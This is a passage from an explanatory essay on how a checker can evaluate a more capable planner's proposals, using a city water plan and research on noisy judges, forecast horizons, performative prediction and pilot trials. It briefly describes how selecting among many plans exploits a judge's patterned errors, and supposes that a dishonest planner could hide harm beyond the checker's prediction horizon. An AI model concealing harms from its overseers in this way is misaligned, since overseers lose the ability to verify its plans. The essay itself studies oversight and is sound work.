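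The evidence on world events is harder to interpret. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which found no clear lead for either side.

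On some questions, however, forecasters see the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in its reply *Not So Fast* that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) compared the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with those prices. Of those with enough finished questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it.

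Someone checking a water plan can't copy a good betting price, as an election forecaster sensibly might, because nobody bets on whether a particular river will corrode a particular city's pipes. The checker also has to predict what will happen both if the city adopts the plan and if it doesn't, whereas most forecasting questions are only about what will happen.

### What a noisy judge is worth

Even a judge who is often wrong can help to choose between plans. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculated how much. Suppose someone collects $N$ plans and picks the one that a judge scores highest. Let $Q$ be a plan's true quality and $J$ the judge's score, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. If $Q$ and $J$ together follow a normal distribution, then

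$$Q=\rho J+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is noise that has nothing to do with the judge's score. Choosing the plan with the highest $J$ neither raises nor lowers its expected $Z$, which stays at zero. The expected quality of the chosen plan is therefore $\rho$ times the expected highest score.

A judge with a correlation of 0.5 thus achieves half the possible gain. With 50 plans, the highest score is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge would find a plan that good, while the noisy judge finds one about 1.12 above. On average, then, the winning plan's score overstates its lead over the mean by a factor of two. Collecting more plans makes up for a noisy judge only slowly. To do as well as a perfect judge choosing from 10 plans, this judge would need nearly 600.

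If the same assumptions held for laboratory experiments, the best agent in Tu and colleagues' test would also give about half the possible gain. A correlation of 0.17, the figure for the effectiveness of the AI ideas, would give about a sixth. More plans always help a little if the judge's scores have any positive correlation with quality and the errors are noise. This is a more hopeful answer to the worry that Drexler's proposal of asking for fifty plans mostly helps a bad one look excellent.

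But a judge's errors often have a pattern, and a wide enough search will find the plans that benefit from it. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with tiny programs, whose quality they could measure exactly by running them. Their judge was a statistical model that scored each program by the instructions it contained, without running it. As the number of candidates grew, the top-scoring program improved up to around 512 candidates and then got worse, even though its score kept rising. With 2,048 candidates, it got only 10% of the test cases right, compared with 8% for a program picked at random and 83% for the best program by actual tests.

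In a second test with a much larger set of possible programs, quality levelled off instead of falling, but the simple formula was still wrong. A judge with a correlation of about 0.5 chose programs 32% as good as a perfect judge's from 4,096 candidates. On ordinary coding problems, AI judges with a correlation of 0.12 made choices 74% as good as a perfect judge's from 32 candidates, because they were good at recognising the best answers. The correlation across all plans can therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge picks the best one.

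This can happen even when the planner is honest. When Reddy M and Karmakar instructed a language model to write answers that would fool an AI judge, its scores did not rise. But picking the highest-scoring of many honest answers produced large gaps between score and quality. Likewise, if an honest planner simulates thousands of water plans and submits the one that scores best, that plan may have won because of a flaw in the simulation. Fresh simulation runs can expose a plan that scored well by luck, but they repeat any error in the simulation model itself.

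Retraining the judge on real results can improve it. In the experiments with small programs, running the candidates the judge rated highest and retraining it on the results cut the gap between score and quality from about 0.27 to almost nothing. But a small program runs in a fraction of a second, while a city may wait years to learn how a single water plan turned out. At best, the city can try a few plans on a small scale first.

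## How far ahead a plan's consequences can be predicted

A city can't wait twenty years to see how a new water supply turns out, so it has to predict the effects, some of which are unpredictable that far ahead. A system's predictability horizon is the time beyond which forecasts of it are no more accurate than assuming its long-run average behaviour. For example, a forecaster can say that a river will probably be low in August ten years from now, because it usually is, but not whether it will rain on the 14th. A checker who can estimate the horizon can tell which of a planner's forecasts are worth checking closely and which ones nobody could have made reliably.

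### Errors that double

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed how small errors ruin long forecasts. He simplified the equations for a fluid heated from below, then reduced part of their behaviour to one rule. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 if it is below one half. If the number is above one half, the rule subtracts it from 1 and doubles the result. The rule involves no chance, but when it is applied repeatedly, two nearly equal starting numbers soon lead to very different results.

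| Step | Starting from 0.200 | Starting from 0.201 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.272 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

The difference doubles at every step. More generally, if an error starts at $e_0$ and doubles every $T$ days, it is $e_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$ after $t$ days. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest one the user can tolerate, $E$. Setting the two equal and solving for $t$ gives

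$$\text{horizon} = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right).$$

If the user of the table can tolerate an error of 0.1, the starting error of 0.001 is 1% of the tolerance. The error reaches the tolerance after $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ doublings, which matches the table, where it passes 0.1 between steps 6 and 7. If each doubling takes two days, the forecast stays within tolerance for 13.3 days. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurement adds only 3.32 doublings, or 6.6 days. A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error of about $10^{-55}$ of the tolerance.

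A checker can estimate the horizon for a real system in four steps:

1. Choose the tolerance, which is how wrong the forecast can be before it would change the decision. For the predictability horizon itself, use the typical error of someone who always forecasts the long-run average.
2. Estimate the error in today's measurements.
3. Find the doubling time. Lorenz suggested running a model from two almost identical starting states and seeing how fast the runs separate.
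4. Compare the result with old forecasts. If forecasts made ten days ahead have done no better than the average, the horizon is less than ten days, whatever the formula gives.

The last step matters because the formula assumes a perfect model. The formula also gives a single number, while the real horizon depends on the state of the system. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The faster these forecasts spread apart, the less predictable the weather is at that time.

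### A limit that better measurements can't move

In the system Lorenz described in 1963, better measurements always make it possible to predict further ahead, if only a little. In 1969 he proposed that some systems have a fixed limit on how far ahead they can be predicted, which no improvement in the measurements can extend. Palmer argues that this limit is the real butterfly effect, although people usually associate the name with the 1963 paper.

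In weather forecasts, errors grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days, errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside each cloud double faster still. Errors at small scales then spread to larger ones. A better model that includes smaller eddies therefore also includes errors that grow more quickly.

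Palmer's example is a weather model that is accurate for seven days and divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 kilometres wide. Halving the boxes adds 3.5 days if errors at the new scale grow twice as fast, halving them again adds 1.75 days, and so on. The total is

$$7 \times \left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\cdots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

The table compares this with a system whose errors double every two days at every scale, so each halving of the starting error extends the prediction by two days.

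| Number of halvings | Same doubling time at every scale | Errors grow faster at smaller scales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 9 days | 10.5 days |
| 3 | 13 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 27 days | 13.99 days |
| 20 | 47 days | Just under 14 days |

Nobody has shown that the atmosphere must behave as the last column shows. Palmer noted in 2024 that no one knew whether the equations of fluid motion have such a predictability limit. The limit disappears if the small eddies carry too little of the energy. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that it uses equations for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a particular distribution of energy across scales.

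Simulations with modern weather models give a similar figure. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be skilfully forecast about ten days ahead. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the methods and experiments behind this estimate. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) restates the finding that a nearly perfect model with a tenth of today's starting error would add at most five days. By the formula, gaining five days from a tenfold reduction in starting error means that errors double every 1.5 days.

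### What AI has added to weather forecasts

AI has recently brought practical forecasts closer to the limit of prediction, wherever that is. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that previously took about a decade. The model forecasts up to 15 days ahead and can produce 1,000 possible futures for each storm.

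Through September 6, 2026, an AI model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). If errors doubled every two days, making them 30% smaller would allow forecasts about one day further ahead with the same accuracy. The model's forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

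*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while the AI model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. But even good models can change their forecasts drastically from one run to the next. The center's forecasters adjust theirs more gradually and accept slightly larger errors, because evacuations depend on a steady forecast. A checker who sees a planner's forecast change sharply with every update should suspect that the event is near or beyond the limit of what can be predicted.

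### Thirty days, with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim started GraphCast, an AI weather model, from a standard reconstruction of the weather at a given moment and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%. For a subset of 61 starting times, the forecasts were still useful after 27.5 days and retained some skill at 33 days.

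Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it predicts. Vonich and Hakim claim only that good starting conditions exist, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in advance. Their existence would still count against a strict two-week limit, under which no starting conditions should give a good forecast a month ahead.

However, the improved starting conditions might have worked by cancelling out GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim used the same conditions in Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the error at day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted the model instead. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost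 as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions.

Vonich and Hakim then kept only the changes to the starting conditions that improved both models' forecasts. GraphCast's gain from changing the starting conditions fell from 79% to 31%, so the changes had probably produced much of the original gain by compensating for the model's own errors. Vonich and Hakim are now less sure that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit on prediction, and they ask where meaningful improvement ends and overfitting begins.

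Comparing two runs of an AI model, as Lorenz did with his model, also can't settle the question. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that tiny errors did not grow rapidly in AI models as they do in physics-based models, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Tiny errors did grow rapidly in the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward one hour at a time, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version that moves forward 24 hours at a time.

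Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the coarse models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions bring. This helps the models predict next week's weather, but it can mislead anyone using them to estimate how far ahead prediction is possible. A planner who tests a plan in a simulation without small, fast events may find that changing the starting conditions barely changes the results, and wrongly conclude that the real system is equally steady.

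### Online posts and children's lives

The formula applies only when errors grow at a regular rate, and nobody has found such a rate for most social systems. Researchers instead measure how much of the variation in an outcome the best available model explains. A score of 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and their colleagues tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. They had an unprecedented amount of data on users, content and how earlier posts had done, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter, and concluded that the realistic limit was not far above what they had achieved. This estimate depends on how well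 the simulation matches real sharing, so it is less certain than the result on real posts.

Predicting becomes easier once a post has begun to spread. *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013) describes a method that uses the first steps of each cascade (the chain of people passing a post on) to predict whether it will grow past a given size. The method was right more than 90% of the time on data from over 8 million tweets. Predicting whether a cascade will pass a given size is easier than predicting how large it will become, and high accuracy is less impressive if most cascades stay small. But the method also did significantly better than one based on simpler features of the same early steps.

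In *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on people's lives. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. These models were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the prediction technique.

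Researchers have since debated whether lives are unpredictable or the data were too limited. Salganik and some of the original researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and found support for both views. Some errors came from factors the surveys didn't cover, and others from events that happened after the last survey. Larger samples and better questions could reduce some of the error, but a survey of nine-year-olds cannot record what happens to them later.

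This means that a city can predict little about what one household will do, and not much more about which water-saving campaign will catch on. Experts had similar trouble ranking programmes meant to get people to exercise.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A reflexive system is one whose behaviour changes in response to predictions or plans made about it. Suppose a city publishes a forecast that summer demand for water will reach 120% of what its pumps can deliver. Publishing the forecast makes it wrong, because residents read it and save water, and demand reaches only 90%.

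A published forecast can often be right even when it affects the outcome, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose demand is 150 minus half the forecast, both as percentages of capacity. A forecast of 100 then produces a demand of 100. More generally, suppose every possible demand lies within some range, say from 0 to 200, and demand changes smoothly with the forecast. Demand can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 200, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

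The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make demand jump. If demand is 120 after any forecast of 100 or less, and 80 after any higher forecast, no published forecast can be correct. Even when a correct forecast exists, the city has to know how residents will react to find it.

If the city doesn't know, it can keep adjusting its forecast, for example by using the previous year's demand as each year's forecast. The table shows the results for the mild reaction above and for a stronger one, in which demand is 250 minus 1.5 times the forecast. The correct forecast is 100 in both cases.

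| Year | Forecast, mild reaction | Forecast, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 |
| 3 | 105 | 145 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 101.3 | 201.3 |

With the mild reaction, the forecasts settle at 100. With the strong one, they swing further away every year. Perdomo and colleagues gave a general condition for this in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies models that change the data they are trying to predict. Someone repeatedly retrains a model on the data that its last version brought about. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the theorem, the process settles on a single stable model whenever

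$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model. The loss is the penalty for errors, $\gamma$ is the least amount by which it curves upwards around its best value, and $\beta$ is the most its slope can change when the data or the model change. If the loss is half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 for the mild reaction and 1.5 for the strong one.

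The condition is easier to meet if only some people react to the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) implies that if half the demand ignores the forecast, the strong reaction counts as 0.75 instead of 1.5, and the forecasts settle again. But if the loss has no minimum curvature ($\gamma = 0$), retraining may never settle, however weak the reaction.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also proves that the only stable point can be the worst possible choice. For example, suppose a city subsidises water-saving appliances. A programme of size $s$ costs $s^2/2$ and saves $s$ times the residents' enthusiasm. Enthusiasm is $0.75s$, because people talk more about a bigger programme. Each year the city assumes that last year's enthusiasm will continue and picks the best size for it, which equals that enthusiasm. Starting from 10, the programme shrinks to 7.5, then 5.6, and eventually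 towards zero. Staying at 10 would have saved 75 every year at a cost of 50. The city's forecasts get more accurate as it approaches the worst outcome, so a checker who looked only at their accuracy would approve the plan.

A plan can change behaviour even if nobody publishes a forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data may stop holding when a government bases a policy on them, because people change what they expect. For example, in the 1950s and 1960s, years with higher inflation tended to have lower unemployment. But a government that accepts permanently higher inflation to get more jobs may not get them, because workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

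This objection, known as the Lucas critique, suggests checking whether a plan relies on behavior observed under a different policy. If a water plan assumes that residents will cut their use by 15% whenever the city asks, because they did so in two past droughts, the checker should ask what they will do when the city asks every summer. The critique doesn't show how much their behavior will change, and some habits survive a new policy. Evidence from a city that already asks every summer would help more than a longer record from one that rarely asks.

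### An insect that adapted in one country and not in another

Living things can adapt to a plan without knowing about it. The pink bollworm is a caterpillar that eats cotton bolls. From the 1990s, farmers planted cotton engineered to kill it with a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Biologists expected resistance to spread, because any bollworms that happened to tolerate the protein would survive and breed.

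US regulators therefore required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton nearby. Susceptible moths from these refuges would mate with the rare resistant ones, and most of the offspring would still be susceptible. In Arizona, resistance stayed rare for more than a decade. Farmers there later released sterile moths as well, and in 2018 the government declared US cotton free of the pest. India approved the cotton in 2002 and also required refuges, but many farmers did not plant them. By 2010 the seed company Monsanto had confirmed resistant bollworms in Gujarat.

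Biologists had predicted that resistance would evolve, and that was enough to design a defence, though nobody could have predicted which field would produce the first resistant population or in what year. A checker in India who knew nothing about the genetics could still have asked what would happen if farmers ignored the refuge rule.

### Predictable ends by unpredictable paths

The best argument against worrying about how far ahead we can predict is that a plan with feedback doesn't need long forecasts. We can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner even though we can't predict its moves, because it responds to whatever the beginner does. Similarly, an operator who opens a valve when a tank runs low can keep the tank nearly full for years without forecasting demand.

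Regular correction can keep a plan within tolerance beyond the horizon of a single forecast. Suppose errors double every two days and each new measurement has an error of 1% of the tolerance. By the horizon formula, a forecast made once fails after 13.3 days. If the operator measures and corrects every two days, the error grows to only 2% of the tolerance before each correction, and the plan can continue indefinitely. If a correction takes 20 days to have any effect, the error doubles ten times in the meantime and reaches about ten times the tolerance. The delay between a problem and an effective response therefore has to be shorter than the horizon.

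Palmer describes how relief agencies already choose in advance the probability of extreme weather at which they will send supplies, based on costs and benefits. If sending supplies costs $1 million and saves $5 million when a disaster happens, sending them is worthwhile on average whenever the probability is above 20%. A checker can approve that rule without predicting any storm, by checking the two amounts and whether disasters have followed about a fifth of the forecasts that gave a 20% chance.

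Averages can also be predictable when details are not. Lorenz noted in 1963 that turbulence often has regular statistics despite its irregular details. A city can plan for the share of summers that will be dry without knowing which ones, and for total water demand without knowing when each person will use water.

This answer is good enough for much of a water plan, but it fails in several situations:

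- The harm comes before anyone can respond. By the time a blood test shows that a child has absorbed lead, switching back to the reservoir can't undo it.
- Nobody measures the right thing. An operator who watches only the water level in the tank will never notice the lead.
- The average moves. Old river records are a poor guide if the climate is changing.
- A few extreme cases decide the result. A dam that copes with the average flood can still fail in the largest one.
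- Someone learns the rule and exploits it. If the city always lifts its restrictions when the reservoir is 60% full, large users may wait for that day and then all draw water at once.

### What a better planner can promise

Yudkowsky expects a very capable AI to know more than its checkers, but a prediction horizon limits that advantage because it applies to the planner too. If errors double every two days, a planner who measures everything a thousand times more accurately than the checker can predict only about 20 days further ahead. If the system has a fixed limit of the kind Lorenz proposed in 1969, the difference could be much smaller. When a plan depends on the exact state of such a system a year from now, the checker can reject it without understanding how the planner made the forecast.

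But those 20 days could matter, because a planner that can predict 33 days ahead knows things about the third and fourth weeks that a checker limited to 13 days can't confirm, and a dishonest planner could hide a harm there. The checker may also underestimate how far ahead prediction is possible. Someone who rejected a good three-day hurricane forecast because earlier models could manage only two days would have made this mistake. A record of similar forecasts, made before the events and scored afterwards, is better evidence of what can be predicted than the checker's own judgment.

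A planner can also make the world more predictable by controlling it. A dam makes next month's flow downstream easier to forecast, and a contract fixes a price that would otherwise move with the market. The checker then has to determine whether the dam will hold and the supplier will stay in business, which may be easier than predicting next month's rainfall.

When an effect is too far ahead for anyone to predict, the checker can ask the planner to replace the forecast with a commitment. The city could promise to test 200 household taps every month and return to the reservoir within a week if lead rises above a set level, instead of promising that river water won't corrode the pipes over the next twenty years. The checker can find out today whether the laboratory can run the tests and whether the connection to the reservoir still works.

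## Trying the plan on a small scale first

Nobody can calculate exactly how much lead river water will dissolve from a particular city's pipes, but the city can dig up some old pipes and run treated river water through them in a laboratory. It can then supply the water to a few neighbourhoods and test their taps. The neighbourhood trial is a pilot, a small, real test of a plan before the full rollout.

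A pilot lets the checker observe some of the plan's consequences instead of predicting them. For those consequences, the checker needs only a way to measure what happened, not a world model as good as the planner's. But someone still has to predict whether the rest of the city will respond as the pilot neighbourhoods did, and such predictions are often wrong.

### Setting up a pilot

Suppose the city's pipes form 60 zones, and engineers can supply each one separately. A pilot then involves five choices:

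1. Sites. The city draws zones at random from all 60 instead of taking volunteers. This protects against a result that holds only where the pipes are new or the residents keen.
2. The unit of randomisation, meaning whatever a coin toss assigns to the new plan or the old one. Tossing a coin protects against mistaking an existing difference for an effect of the plan. The unit here has to be a whole zone, because houses on the same main drink the same water.
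3. The outcome, such as lead at the tap after six months. Fixing it in advance stops people from picking whichever result looks best. If a useless plan has 20 unrelated outcomes and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.
4. The stopping rule. One part protects residents, by returning them to the reservoir if lead passes a set level. Another part protects the conclusion. Someone who tests for a significant difference at ten points during the trial, and stops at the first one, has about a 19% chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist, instead of 5%.
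5. The stages of expansion, such as 6 zones, then 20, then 60. Stages limit how many people a hidden fault can harm, and the zones still waiting serve as a comparison.

Randomising zones instead of households makes the result less precise, because households in the same zone resemble each other. If each zone has $m$ households and the correlation between two households in a zone is $\rho$, the sample is worth only as much as an independent one that is smaller by a factor of

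$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 zones of 100 households and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so 2,000 households give about as much information as 336 independent ones. Measuring ten times as many households in the same zones would raise this only to about 393, while adding zones would raise it much more.

### Who runs the plan, and where

Contract teachers seemed like a safe choice for Kenya because trials in several countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired them. These extra teachers work on short contracts at low pay, and schools can let them go if they do badly. When the government decided to hire contract teachers nationwide, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested whether it mattered who ran the scheme (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018).

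The researchers randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three equal groups. One group got no extra teacher. The charity World Vision ran the scheme in the second group, and the Ministry of Education ran it in the third, with the same contracts. In the charity's schools, test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the ministry's schools, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for the ministry's schools is less certain, because their pupils happened to start with somewhat higher scores and it depends on whether the analysis adjusts for that.

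Both organisations filled about the same share of posts, and differences between the teachers explain little of the gap. But the ministry's teachers waited longer for their pay, and schools where pay came late improved less. Politics probably mattered too, because teachers who expect a permanent job have less reason to worry about losing a temporary one. In October 2010, four months after the pilot's teachers started work, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers without waiting for the results. The national union demanded permanent jobs for them, which the government granted in 2011.

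The most successful version combined higher pay with training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers. It raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations, though Bold and colleagues assigned only 16 schools to it. The government didn't adopt it. For the water plan, the Kenyan result suggests that the city's own staff should run the pilot treatment plant, rather than the designer's engineers.

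The choice of trial sites can mislead people even when the same company runs every trial. Opower sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analysed 111 randomised trials of Opower's programmes, covering 8.6 million households. The first ten trials succeeded, but predictions based on them substantially overstated the savings at the next 101 sites, even though the predictions used detailed data on individual households.

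Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Allcott explains that utilities also began with customers who used a lot of energy, so the average effect fell as the programme reached everyone else. More trials at the same kind of site would not have corrected either source of error.

### What changes when everyone gets it

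An ordinary trial compares people who receive help with people who don't. This comparison overstates the benefit if helping the first group harms the second. For example, a city might send its best leak-repair crews to the pilot zones, leaving the other zones to wait longer. The pilot zones would then look better even if the city had fixed no more leaks in total.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a French trial designed to detect this. The programme gave unemployed young graduates intensive help with finding work. The researchers sorted 235 local areas into groups of five. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers who would get the programme: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose the individuals.

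In preliminary figures that Crépon and colleagues presented in 2012, eligible unemployed men who were offered help were 5.1 percentage points more likely to have a lasting job after six months than men in the same areas who were not offered it. An ordinary trial would have measured that difference. But the men without an offer were 3.9 points less likely to have such a job than similar men in areas with no programme. Compared with those areas, the gain was only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Women showed no sign of this displacement. The later working paper concluded that the programme's gains were temporary and that it had very little net benefit.

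Expanding a plan can also use up something scarce. In the late 1980s, Tennessee's STAR experiment randomly placed pupils and teachers at 79 schools in classes of about 15 or 22, and pupils in the smaller classes learned more. *Class size and student outcomes* (Chingos, 2012) reports that laws to reduce class sizes then became popular. California spent more than $1 billion a year to cut classes in the early grades from 30 pupils to 20.

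This created 25,000 teaching posts in two years, and many went to people who had never taught before. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) estimated that smaller classes raised schools' average mathematics scores by 0.10 standard deviations and that having a first-year teacher lowered them by the same amount, so a class that got both gained nothing. STAR could not have revealed this, because a trial in 79 schools hardly affects the supply of teachers.

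The state as a whole still gained. A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of first-year teachers causes an average loss of only 0.02. But the new teachers were unevenly spread. In an earlier version of the study, Jepsen and Rivkin found that in schools with mostly Black pupils, worse teaching cancelled part of the benefit and sometimes all of it. The share of inexperienced teachers fell back close to its old level within a few years, so the shortage was a reason to expand more slowly rather than abandon the plan. California also had no statewide tests until 1997–98, after the programme had started, so researchers had no scores from before the change.

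### Results that were too good to begin with

Sometimes a plan does worse at full scale because the early results exaggerated its effect. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares two sets of trials of nudges. Nudges are small changes, such as a reworded letter, that encourage people to do something without forcing them. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points. The average was 1.4 points in the other set, 126 trials covering 23 million people, which included every trial by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States.

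About 70% of the difference came from journals publishing mainly successes, and small samples made the problem worse. Suppose a nudge really adds 1.4 points, and a small study of it has a standard error of 4 points. A positive result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 7.8 points. If journals publish only significant successes, every published result from such studies will be at least 5.6 times the true effect.

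Most of the remaining difference came from the nudges themselves. For instance, journal studies and government units differed in how much they relied on letters or in-person contact, which DellaVigna and Linos think reflects the constraints on government. A checker who sees the results of one impressive pilot should ask how large it was and how many others the planner ran.

### Mosquitoes in Yogyakarta

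A trial of *Wolbachia* in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta avoided most of these problems. This bacterium makes *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes much less likely to transmit dengue. Infected females pass it to their offspring, and when an infected male mates with an uninfected female, her eggs don't hatch. If people release enough infected mosquitoes, the bacterium can therefore spread through the local mosquito population and stay there.

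In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, Adi Utarini and colleagues divided much of the city into 24 areas and randomly chose 12 for releases. Over the next two years, clinics tested patients who came in with a fever. Dengue had caused the fever in 9.4% of patients from the untreated areas and 2.3% of those from the treated ones. The researchers estimated that the releases had prevented 77% of dengue cases.

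The trial had to randomise areas rather than households. Mosquitoes fly from house to house, so randomising households would have mixed the two groups, and the bacterium could never have taken over a mosquito population. Each area was about a square kilometre, which was large enough for the bacterium to take over. Some mosquitoes and many people still crossed the boundaries, but that would tend to make the effect look smaller than it was. The trial also measured illness in people, not just infection in mosquitoes.

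After the trial, the team released mosquitoes in the comparison areas and in two neighbouring districts, and Indonesia's health ministry later chose five more cities. Releases in Brazil, which had begun before the Yogyakarta results came out, worked less evenly. Researchers estimated that dengue fell by 69% in Niterói but only 38% in nearby Rio de Janeiro, where about a third of the mosquitoes they tested carried the bacterium. Neither Brazilian study was randomised, so the difference is less certain than the Yogyakarta result. But because researchers know how the method works, a new city can measure the share of mosquitoes carrying the bacterium and learn early whether its releases are on course. The trial could not show whether people elsewhere would accept the mosquitoes. In Bali, officials postponed releases in 2023 after residents objected.

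### Three trials of AI tutors

Researchers know much less about why AI tutors work in some places and not in others. In 2026 three randomised trials reported very different results:

- Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone. Teachers set the goals of each lesson, students worked in pairs with Google's tutor, and the class then discussed what they had learned.
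- Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied middle schools in Tennessee, where struggling students practised mathematics on the website Khan Academy and could ask its AI tutor for hints.
- Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland that drew on each instructor's course materials.

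| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 48 classrooms | Remedial groups in 18 schools | 2,379, with 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Who decided when to use the tutor | Mostly the teacher | The student | The student |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 on a mathematics test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test | −0.37 on final grades, among sections of the same course |

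The numbers are not directly comparable, because a test score and a course grade measure different things. They are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Sierra Leone is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, mainly because the trial randomised 48 classrooms instead of 1,763 individual students. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and scored the tests. Across all Maryland courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated loss was 0.29 and was not statistically significant at the usual level.

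How students used the tutors may help explain the differences. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students reached the planned 12 hours, and students were mainly trying to get an answer in only 5% of conversations. In Tennessee, the typical student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and the gains were similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. In Maryland, about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and students with access took part much less in online course activities such as discussions and quizzes.

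But the three trials differed in country, age group, software and teaching, so we can't tell from them which of these mattered. The university setting alone can't explain the Maryland result either. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more with instructor-designed tools, such as a tutor that lets students lead and withholds the final answer.

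The Maryland trial is also an example of a useful pilot. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Relying on the Sierra Leone result instead would have led the provost to expect a benefit.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

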